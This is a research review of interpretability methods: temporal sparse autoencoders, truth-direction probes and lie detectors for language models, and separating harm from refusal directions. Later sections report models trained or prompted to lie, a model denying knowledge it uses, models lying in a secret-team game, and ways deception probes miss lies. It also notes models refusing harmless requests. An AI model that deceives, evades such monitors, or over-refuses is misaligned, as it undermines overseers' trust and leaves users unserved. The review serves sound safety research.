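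*Spectral Probing* (2022) describes a probe that learns how much weight to give each wave. It identified topics with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for a probe on unfiltered vectors, and it gave more weight to slow waves. Part of this gain comes from the task, because every token in a document has the same topic label and the slowest waves are close to an average over the document. The filtered probe therefore gets evidence from many tokens, while the unfiltered one gets a single vector.

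The result for speech acts is a problem for any method with only two speeds, because what a sentence says or does may change at a speed between slow and fast. Bhalla and colleagues suggest using more than two levels in future work.

### One sentence through the training

Bhalla and colleagues divide the SAE's roughly 16,000 features in advance. The first 20% are high-level features, intended for meaning, and the other 80% are low-level features, intended for grammar and word choice. About 20 features are active per token.

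For the hidden vector **x** of "plants", the SAE makes two reconstructions, one from the high-level features alone and one from all the features. The reconstruction loss adds the two errors:

|**x** − **x̂**_high|² + |**x** − **x̂**_all|².

The high-level features therefore have to capture as much of the vector as they can by themselves, and the low-level features fill in the rest. The earlier Matryoshka SAE uses the same loss.

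The temporal SAE adds a contrastive term. Training takes tokens in neighbouring pairs, such as "plants" and "convert", and mixes *N* pairs from different texts. Let **z**′ᵢ be the high-level feature values of the first token in pair *i* and **z**ᵢ those of the second. The term is

−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [exp(*s*(**z**ᵢ, **z**′ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(**z**ᵢ, **z**′ⱼ))],

where *s* is the cosine, plus the same expression with the two tokens exchanged. It resembles the loss that Saha and colleagues used for paraphrases, with neighbouring tokens in place of paraphrases.

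Suppose there are only two pairs, "plants convert" and "defendant appealed", the second of which comes from a court report. The table shows one of the loss's two expressions for three ways of using the high-level features.

| What the high-level features mark | Cosine within a pair | Cosine between pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (biology or law) | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Word class (noun or verb) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
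| The same thing at every token | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

A feature that marks topic gives the lowest loss. One that marks word class gives a high loss because each pair joins a noun to a verb. A feature that never changes is perfectly smooth, but its loss is just as high because it doesn't distinguish the two texts.

The SAE needs pairs only during training, and afterwards it reads one token at a time. It can mark "convert" as biology only because the model's attention heads have already brought in information from "Photosynthesis" and "plants".

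The loss doesn't rule out grammar in the high-level half. A high-level feature for plural nouns raises the contrastive term, but it also lowers the first reconstruction error, so training may keep it. Nothing in the loss keeps meaning out of the low-level half either.

### What each half contains

Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma2-2b. They tested them mainly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. They used separate sets of probes to identify the subject of the question a token came from (which they call semantics), the question itself (context) and the token's word class (syntax).

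Probes on the temporal SAE's features identified the subject and the question clearly better than probes on a Matryoshka SAE's features, and they identified word class about as well. Most of the information about subject and question was in the high-level half. But both halves contained word class about equally, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to the nested reconstruction loss. The training therefore met at most half of the standard for double dissociation, since it concentrated topic in one half without removing grammar from it.

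They also measured how smoothly the features change. For each feature active in a text, they took its largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden vector. They then averaged these values over features, with a lower average meaning smoother features.

| Model | SAE | High-level | Low-level | All features | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Temporal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 94% |
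| | Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 95% |
| Gemma2-2b | Temporal | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 75% |
| | Matryoshka | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 75% |

The contrastive term barely worsens reconstruction. It also hardly changes the features' overall smoothness, but it moves the smoother features into the high-level half.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) reproduced this result in only one of two models. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained temporal SAEs on the same layers of Gemma2-2b and a close variant of Pythia-160m. For Gemma they got the same values, 0.10 for the high-level half and 0.15 for the low-level half. For Pythia the order was reversed, with 0.18 for the high-level half and 0.11 for the low-level half.

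The smoothness measure also depends on the size of a feature's values. A feature that flickers between 0 and 0.1 can score better than one that rises to 5 once and stays there. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far the hidden vector extends along a feature's direction when the feature activates, and what share of the increase over the average remains some tokens later. By this measure, the two halves of the temporal SAE were not clearly separated.

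Individual features can change quickly even when the high-level half as a whole is stable. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports a test on one text with GPT-OSS-20B. The most active high-level feature of a temporal SAE changed at 63% of tokens, compared with 58% for the most active feature of an ordinary SAE. Groups of similar high-level features stayed active longer, for 4.6 tokens on average, but topics usually last much longer than that.

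### Changing the loss and the split

Bhalla and colleagues varied how they trained the temporal SAE on Pythia-160m and tested each version with probes that used five features. The table shows the change in probe accuracy from the standard temporal SAE, in percentage points.

| Change | Subject | Question | Word class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token, not the previous one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
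| Make 50% of the features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Make 10% of the features high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Penalise differences between neighbours, without comparing texts | −7 | −10 | +1 |

The paper labels the last row "No Contrastive", but this variant replaces the contrastive term with another penalty on change. Removing the term altogether would leave a Matryoshka SAE with the same 20:80 split, which is the baseline in the main tests. The replacement penalty probably does worse because an SAE can satisfy it with nearly constant features.

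In the first row, the comparison token came from up to about 25 tokens back. Neighbouring words are more likely than distant ones to belong to the same phrase and share grammar, which may be why the change reduced accuracy on word class. It also made the features better at identifying the question but no better at identifying its subject. The loss evidently rewards anything that distinguishes one passage from another, whether or not it is the topic.

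### Finding patterns in preference data

The first application uses a dataset from Anthropic in which people compared two answers from an AI assistant and chose the less harmful one. Developers use such data to train models to refuse harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues averaged each feature's value over the tokens of each text, then looked for the features whose averages differed most between rejected and chosen answers in the first 1,000 examples.

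Several of these features had labels related to harm, such as "crime and malicious activities" (a difference of 0.060) and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions" (0.044). But "transition words and phrases" (0.063) and "legal and formal language" (0.058) were just as prominent, and "the word the" was also among the top 15. The top features of a Matryoshka SAE, including one for bicycle components, seemed mostly unrelated to harm.

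The features for transitions and formal language led the researchers to find a length bias in the data. Rejected answers averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8, a highly significant difference. When one answer was harmful and the other useless, people tended to choose the useless one, which was often a single short sentence. For a question about how a Ponzi scheme works, for example, the rejected answer was a long explanation, while the chosen one only offered to talk about it. The values of the features for transitions and formal language also correlated more strongly with the length difference than those of the harm-related features did.

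A model trained on these preferences could learn to avoid long or formal answers instead of harmful ones. Bhalla and colleagues didn't train such a model, so they showed a risk in the data but didn't test whether it affects behaviour. Their result also shows that a temporal SAE can treat formality, a feature of style, much like a topic, because both last for a whole answer.

### Steering with slow features

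In the second application, Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma2-2b with 30 features, including ones for medical case reports, court citations and cold temperatures. They encoded the hidden vector, raised the value of one feature, decoded the result and added back the SAE's original reconstruction error. They tried nine strengths from 10 to 15,000. They then used Llama-3.3-70B to give the text two grades from 0 to 3, one for how strongly it contained the concept and one for coherence.

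The temporal SAE gave a better trade-off between the two grades than either Bhalla and colleagues' own Matryoshka SAE or a public one for the same model. When they steered with the temporal SAE's feature for medical case reports at a high strength, the model still wrote about a patient's chest X-ray, whereas the corresponding Matryoshka feature made it produce a long run of repeated digits. They attribute the difference to the temporal SAE's training, which encourages features to change slowly. Steering usually holds a feature at a high value for the whole text, which is normal for a slowly changing feature but not for one that responds to a single word.

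The comparison has some weaknesses. The features of the three SAEs don't match exactly. For example, one SAE has a feature for words related to "Colorado or colon", while its counterpart in the public SAE is for the state of Ohio. The public SAE's labels are also more specific, so a text has to match them more closely to get a high grade.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the high-level features. The paper's definition puts these features first, so they should be numbered up to about 3,276. If the published list follows this order, at least seven of the temporal SAE's steering features are low-level, including those for vaccines, smells and metastasis. The reported grades are averages over all the features, so they don't show whether the high-level ones steer better. Nearly all the features also represent topics, so the experiment doesn't test whether a temporal SAE can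 control what a model claims about a topic.

### Is slow information always meaning?

The assumption fits topic and word class well, but these are extreme cases. Formality, document format and the language of a text can all persist for pages without being part of what the text says. Some grammatical information also changes slowly. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) split hidden vectors into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part added by the current token, instead of using fixed groups of features. The predictable part changed slowly and followed the events of a story, but it also contained the correct structure of garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Ordinary SAE features reflected the misleading structure.

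Slow features don't necessarily activate on the words that carry the most content. Luo and colleagues trained an SAE that learns a separate persistence λ for each feature, between 0 and 0.999. The feature's stored value at each token is λ times its previous value plus (1 − λ) times its new activation, so a feature with a high λ changes slowly. Fast features activated disproportionately on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. The slow features may still represent meaning, because models often gather information about a sentence at its punctuation. A probe using the stored values of the slowest features identified the subject of a text almost as well as one using features chosen with subject labels.

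Slow features also miss some meaning. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a temporal SAE on Qwen3.5-9B and looked for a feature that detects backtracking, which means abandoning one plan and trying another. Backtracking often comes with the word "wait", but "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses it without that word. After the researchers removed such cue words from the test passages, the temporal SAE's feature detected backtracking in fewer than 5% of the passages, while an SAE trained on the average vector of a whole passage detected it in 66%.

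The temporal SAE did better on a broader test of meaning. Wang and colleagues took a passage and searched for another from the same document that shared few of its words. With the temporal SAE, the right passage was among the top five results 64.1% of the time, the best score for any SAE that encodes single tokens. An SAE trained to predict a neighbouring passage reached 77.0%. The temporal SAE thus captures more than vocabulary, but it seems to capture the subject of a text more than what the text says about it.

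### Where a feature for lying would fall

A feature for lying could belong to either half, depending on what it detects. A model that plays a deceptive character throughout a conversation might represent that role at every token, like a topic. But a false claim can depend on one word, such as a "not" added after "Photosynthesis is", which can make a true sentence false without changing its topic or style.

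The model can't represent this negation before it reaches "not", but it may carry the information forward to the end of the sentence. A feature that was active over that span would change only twice, so the contrastive term would penalise it very little. The term wouldn't reward it much either, because topic is usually enough to tell the texts in a batch apart. Whether the feature became high-level or low-level would then depend mostly on how much it helped with reconstruction.

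Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, provide some evidence that falsehood can be detected in a model's vectors averaged over a whole answer. They trained an SAE on the average vector of each turn in a conversation. When an assistant wrote that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, a feature labelled "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts" was active in this SAE. They found no such feature for the same answer in an SAE trained on single tokens.

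However, they picked this example by hand, and another active feature was for incorrect answers to this kind of number puzzle. Both features may detect puzzles that the model tends to get wrong, rather than the error itself. Testing the features on correct answers to the same puzzles would help distinguish these explanations. A wrong answer would also count as a lie only if the model represented the right one.

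Bhalla and colleagues tested no features for truth, negation or honesty, so their results don't show whether lying would appear in the high-level or the low-level features. To test this directly, researchers could collect honest and dishonest answers to the same questions, matched for length and style, and train a probe on each half of the temporal SAE. Without such a test, a developer who monitors only the high-level features to avoid grammar may also miss the features that distinguish a lie from the truth.

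## Locating truth and deception when the wording changes

Adding "not" to "The city of Paris is in France" makes the sentence false, while misspelling "city" leaves it true, though both edits involve only one word. A truth detector that reads a model's hidden vectors has to respond to the "not" and ignore the misspelling. Most attempts to build one look for a truth direction, a single direction along which the model's vectors for true statements differ from those for false ones.

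### Computing a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, computed truth directions for the Llama 2 models from lists of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They saved the hidden vector at the end of each statement, usually that of the full stop. They averaged the vectors of the true statements and those of the false statements, and took the difference:

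**d** = **m**_true − **m**_false.

We score a new statement by subtracting the average of all the vectors from its vector and taking the dot product with **d**. A positive score counts as "true".

Marks and Tegmark chose the end of the statement based on an experiment. They used the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which should lead to the answer "FALSE". They then replaced its hidden vectors, one at a time, with those from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Three groups of vectors mattered: those of the city's name, those at the end of the prompt, where the model was already forming its answer, and those around the statement's full stop. The last group seemed most likely to contain a judgement about the whole statement.

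In a second intervention, Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models use the direction. They added **d** to the vectors of false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means the answers did not change. A score of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or called true statements false as confidently as it did false ones. In Llama-2-13B, a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A direction found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about as accurately.

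However, a direction computed from text that is neither true nor false still scored 0.70 and 0.54. Half of that text ended in a likely word and half in an unlikely one. True statements about Spanish words are nearly always more probable than false ones (the correlation is 0.95), so part of the effect may come from how likely a statement is. Negated statements help distinguish truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false.

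### How "not" can reverse the direction

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested truth probes on negated statements. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on other topics classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy. On negated versions of the facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

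A small example shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose a hidden vector has two units. One holds *t*, which is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The other holds 3*a*, where *a* is +1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't. In affirmative statements, *a* always equals *t*, so true statements have the vector (1, 3), false ones have (−1, −3), and the truth direction is **d** = (2, 6).

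| Statement | *t* | *a* | Vector | Score along **d** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 3) | 20 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | (−1, −3) | −20 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −3) | −16 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | (−1, 3) | 16 |

The direction misclassifies every negated statement because it mostly measures whether Paris and the country belong together. If we compute it from all four statements, the association cancels out. The averages are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so **d** is (2, 0) and every score has the right sign.

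The outcome depends on the relative size of the truth and association parts. If they were equally large, the affirmative direction would give every negated statement a score of 0. If truth were three times as large, the direction would classify them all correctly. Marks and Tegmark saw all three stages in Llama-2-13B, where the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposite in the early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. They suggest that the models may represent something like "close association" before they represent truth.

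### A general direction and one that depends on polarity

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler tried to explain why probes fail on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe their solution, which uses two directions. Let *p* be the polarity of a statement, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector is then roughly

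**h** = **m** + *t***g** + *tp***q**,

where **m** is an average vector, **g** is the general truth direction and **q** is the polarity-dependent one. In the example above, **g** is the first unit's axis and **q** the second's, because *tp* equals *a*. A probe trained on both polarities can find **g**, while one trained only on affirmative statements finds a mixture of **g** and **q**.

Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They evaluated probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect sorting, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities sorted such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated ones, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers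 4 to 10 but high in the middle layers.

The two directions account for this change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. The pair of directions that Bürger and colleagues found therefore seems to belong to a transition between layers. In the later layers, truth comes closer to having its own direction, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

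Depth can't explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model and still got reversed scores. Their model was older, their facts were more varied and their probes were not linear, and any of these differences could be the cause.

### Other properties that look like truth

Negation also defeated a method that uses no truth labels. Contrast-consistent search, introduced by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2022, trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, its loss is

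(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if one of them is close to 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. But a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one also has a loss of zero, regardless of whether the sentences are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes came close to this solution. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and their accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups of vectors separately to hide which sentences are negated, but this did not prevent the problem here.

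Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more training data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and for those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, including "commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". A probe could learn any of these properties instead and still get an excellent test score.

Representing truth may also take more than one direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes to find one direction for "true" and another for "false" in 16 models. The two directions were not exact opposites, so a low score for "true" is not quite the same as a high score for "false". The directions were less opposed in the probe that generalised better.

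### Questions, typos and translations

Asking a model whether a statement is correct changes the direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues compared the bare statement "The city of Paris is in France." with the same statement preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. At some layers, a probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy on the questions. Differently worded questions gave closely aligned directions, so the change probably comes from asking the model to judge the statement, which may start a different computation, rather than from the phrasing.

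Harder statements also caused failures. A probe trained on two-city lists, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored 0.57 on five-city lists. The model can check a two-city list by comparing two facts, without counting. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model represented some information about their truth, but along other directions.

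Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested changes that should preserve a statement's meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered clauses to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the truth labels to match. Unlike the studies above, they trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score means that truth has become harder to read from the vectors, not just that its direction has moved.

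The probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.96 on a set of simple true and false sentences in their original wording. The scores fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable for the model. They fell just as fast on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording. Translation lowered the scores more than its effect on predictability would suggest. This is surprising if models represent the same content similarly across languages, but the translations were automatic, and some may have changed the facts.

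Negation hardly affected the retrained probes. This fits the two-unit example, in which a direction computed from negated statements alone sorts them perfectly. The model still represents whether negated statements are true, but along a different direction from the one a probe learns from affirmative sentences. Retraining doesn't solve the problem for a monitor, which has to handle whatever wording a model produces.

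These tests don't settle how truth probes handle ordinary rewording. Severe typos can remove information that a person would need too, and Yoda's word order is rare in real text. Haller and colleagues did not test paraphrases, because it is difficult to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning and are unusual enough.

### False statements, talk about deception, and deceiving

Even a perfect truth detector would not be enough to detect deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. Otherwise, it has either acquired a false belief or learned a fixed response. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that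 are misleading but not false. The table gives an example of each relevant combination.

| What the model does | False statement? | About deception? | Deceiving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "Paris is in Germany" when asked for a false sentence | Yes | No | No |
| Summarises a novel in which a spy betrays a friend | No | Yes | No |
| Denies knowing the user's gender while using it in other answers | Yes | No | Yes |
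| Says "Nobody complained today" to hide last week's complaints | No | No | Yes |

The third case comes from a model that Cooney and colleagues trained to treat every user as female. The model chose the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew the answer and should deny it, then replied that it had no information.

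Marks and Tegmark keep their claims within these limits. Their definition of truth excludes deception. It also excludes obedience, as when a model writes "Paris is in Egypt" because someone asked for a wrong answer.

### Training a probe on honest and dishonest instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception rather than falsehood. According to Cooney and colleagues, each training pair contains the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The statement might be "Comets are icy celestial objects that orbit the sun", with its last few words missing. The probe learns to identify which instruction came before the statement, using the vectors of the statement's tokens.

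The two versions of the statement have identical words and grammar, so the probe can't succeed by detecting negations or long clauses in the reply. But the instructions differ, and attention heads can carry this difference into the reply's vectors. The probe might therefore learn to detect that someone has asked for dishonesty rather than that the model is being dishonest.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while falsely flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores. With a threshold based on whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

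Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high if lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be for a lie.

### Lies that come from training

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on lies that come from prompts and lies that come from training. Cooney and colleagues report that the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did little better than chance in many of its settings, as did an older method based on unrelated follow-up questions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the same collection and counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This rules out honest mistakes, but it also means that every lie counted follows an instruction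 to deceive.

Cooney and colleagues doubt that all the models trained to lie for earlier tests had the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 new ones that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only replies in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. For comparison, they also prompted 31 ordinary models to lie about trivia. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged as lies. Chance is 0.5.

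| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The scores for prompted lies come from the same base models as the scores for trained lies. Across all 31 models, detection improved with the model's general ability, so the detectors were not simply failing on stronger models.

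Some of the loss comes from the threshold. On trained lies, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell only to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies. But the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary text, no longer separated the two. The kind of lie also mattered. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the lie about gender, this probe was near chance as well, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. Training evidently weakened the "Did you lie?" probe, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe could not detect this kind of lie at all.

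Another language model that read the written reasoning was best at detecting trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies by reading the same reasoning, which gives that model an advantage.

### Truth, obedience and likelihood under one prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to find out what the probes respond to instead of lies. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions both as a helpful assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. They kept questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly, and counted the character's answers as lies. This is broader than the definition used by Cooney and colleagues, since a model playing a character may not be deceiving anyone. Von Klinski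 and colleagues chose it because users see the same falsehood either way.

Most probes could tell the two sets of answers apart, but they could have done so by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same prompt, the one describing the character. They also built three tests that set truth against another property:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
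- In the belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the obedience test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Values below 0.5 mean that the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful.

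| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
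| Facts plus forced wrong answers (von Klinski) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same prompt, two of the probes that had seemed to work did worse than chance. The obedience test partly explains this. A true answer in the middle of a conspiracy theorist's conversation departs from the prompt, and a probe that has learned to associate dishonesty with breaking rules will flag it as dishonest. The probe trained on plain facts was much steadier, but it also failed the obedience test.

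The last probe in the table is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data include questions that the model is told to answer incorrectly, so truth conflicts with both obedience and likelihood. Its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge, but its score of 0.98 under the same prompt is good evidence that the confusion had harmed the other probes. Other confusions probably remain, since in Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the three special tests but scored 0.17 under the same prompt.

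The new probe detects statements that contradict the model's answers as an ordinary assistant. In the same-prompt test, the researchers inserted both answers into the model's turn, so the model did not choose to deceive anyone. Such a detector should also flag "Paris is in Germany" when a user has asked for a false sentence, and it has no obvious way to detect a true statement that misleads.

### SAE features labelled "deception"

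In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features with labels about deception are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. The prompt contains an invented record of earlier rounds and makes the model the secret leader of the Fascist team. The other players then demand to know its team, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some were tested only a few times.

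In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. The only relevant feature that was reliably active had a label about secrecy. This is expected, because features get their labels from the passages that activate them most. A feature that responds to stories of betrayal will get the label "deception", but it may stay inactive when a player lies by saying "I am a Liberal", because that sentence doesn't mention betrayal.

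DeLeeuw and colleagues also raised and lowered more than 100 deception-related features in Llama-3.3-70B, and the model kept lying about its team. Lowering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The researchers call these findings preliminary. The models could still have a feature for lying under a different label, or the information could be spread over many features.

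In a second experiment, the researchers ignored the labels and compared all the feature values in a test about insider trading. Runs in which Llama made the illegal trade formed a separate group from runs in which it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may have reflected the subject and format of the text rather than the decision to break the rules. Comparing illegal trades with legal ones in the same format would help determine which they reflected.

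### Controls for phrasing

A good test would vary whether the model lies independently of the wording. The party game could provide one if the model were sometimes a Liberal and sometimes a Fascist, and in each role sometimes said "I am a Liberal" and sometimes "I am a Fascist". Two of the four combinations would be lies, and each role and each sentence would occur equally often in lies and in honest replies. A detector that responded only to the prompt or only to the reply would be right half the time.

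A linear probe that only adds evidence about the role to evidence about the claim can't get all four right either. The scores of the two lies would have the same total as those of the two honest replies, the same limit that affected Denning and colleagues' test of who did what to whom. A probe can pass only if the model itself has computed whether the role and claim match. Models, however, have little reason to claim falsely that they are Fascists. Researchers could insert that reply, but it would not be the model's own lie, so they would need a second game that gives models a reason to tell it.

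Researchers should then test the probe on the same lies in other words, including negations, paraphrases and translations, without retraining it or moving its threshold. It should give "I am not a Fascist" and "I've been on the Liberal side all along" about the same score when the same player says them. Nonsense sentences modelled on the Jabberwocky tests would provide a further check, because a probe that still separates them into honest and dishonest must be using their form. A classifier given only the text would provide another. If it does as well as the probe, the test does not show that the hidden vectors add anything.

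A test of a deception probe should measure false alarms separately on cases such as honest summaries of stories about lying, falsehoods the user requested, and honest mistakes. Ordinary replies contain few of these, so a probe with a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary text could still flag many of them. The test should also include kinds of lies that were absent from the probe's training data, including lies the model learned during its own training rather than from a prompt.

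No detector described here has passed all these controls. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors are far from being able to support claims about a model's beliefs, such as "this model does not believe that it has a hidden goal", with at least 95% confidence. Even on prompted lies, and after extensive tuning, their best probe on GLM 5.1, a large open model, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. They find it more plausible to use lie detectors as one of several auditing tools. A probe that responds to misbehaviour in general could be useful for that purpose, provided that auditors investigate its alarms by other means and don't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of honesty.

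## Locating value representations and editing them without damage to grammar

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process may have represented the request as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmless and refused anyway. These faults call for different edits, so a developer first has to know whether the model's judgement of harm and its tendency to refuse lie along different directions.

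### Harm and refusal

Earlier work had found a direction that controls refusal, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Llama and Qwen chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared hidden vectors at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a marker that ends the user's turn.

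At both the end of the request and the end of the prompt, they took the average vector of harmful requests that the model refused and the average vector of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the model's mistakes. Harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted were closer to the harmful average at the end of the request, but closer to the harmless average at the end of the prompt. The vectors therefore seem to reflect harm at the first place and the coming reply at the second. In Llama 2, the harm direction from the end of the request and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

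Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmful request is then "Certainly", which sounds like agreement rather than refusal.

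| Request | Change to the vectors | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harm direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harm direction | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | No |

The harm direction must do more than trigger refusal words, because adding it produced "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues infer from the unchanged "No" for harmless requests that the model's judgement stayed the same. But the refusal direction also produced "No" for harmful requests, so it may promote "No" whatever the model's judgement is. In an online discussion, Zhao and colleagues accept that the direction may elicit typical refusal words, which is shallower than a decision to decline. They also found that harm directions vary more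 between risk categories than refusal directions do.

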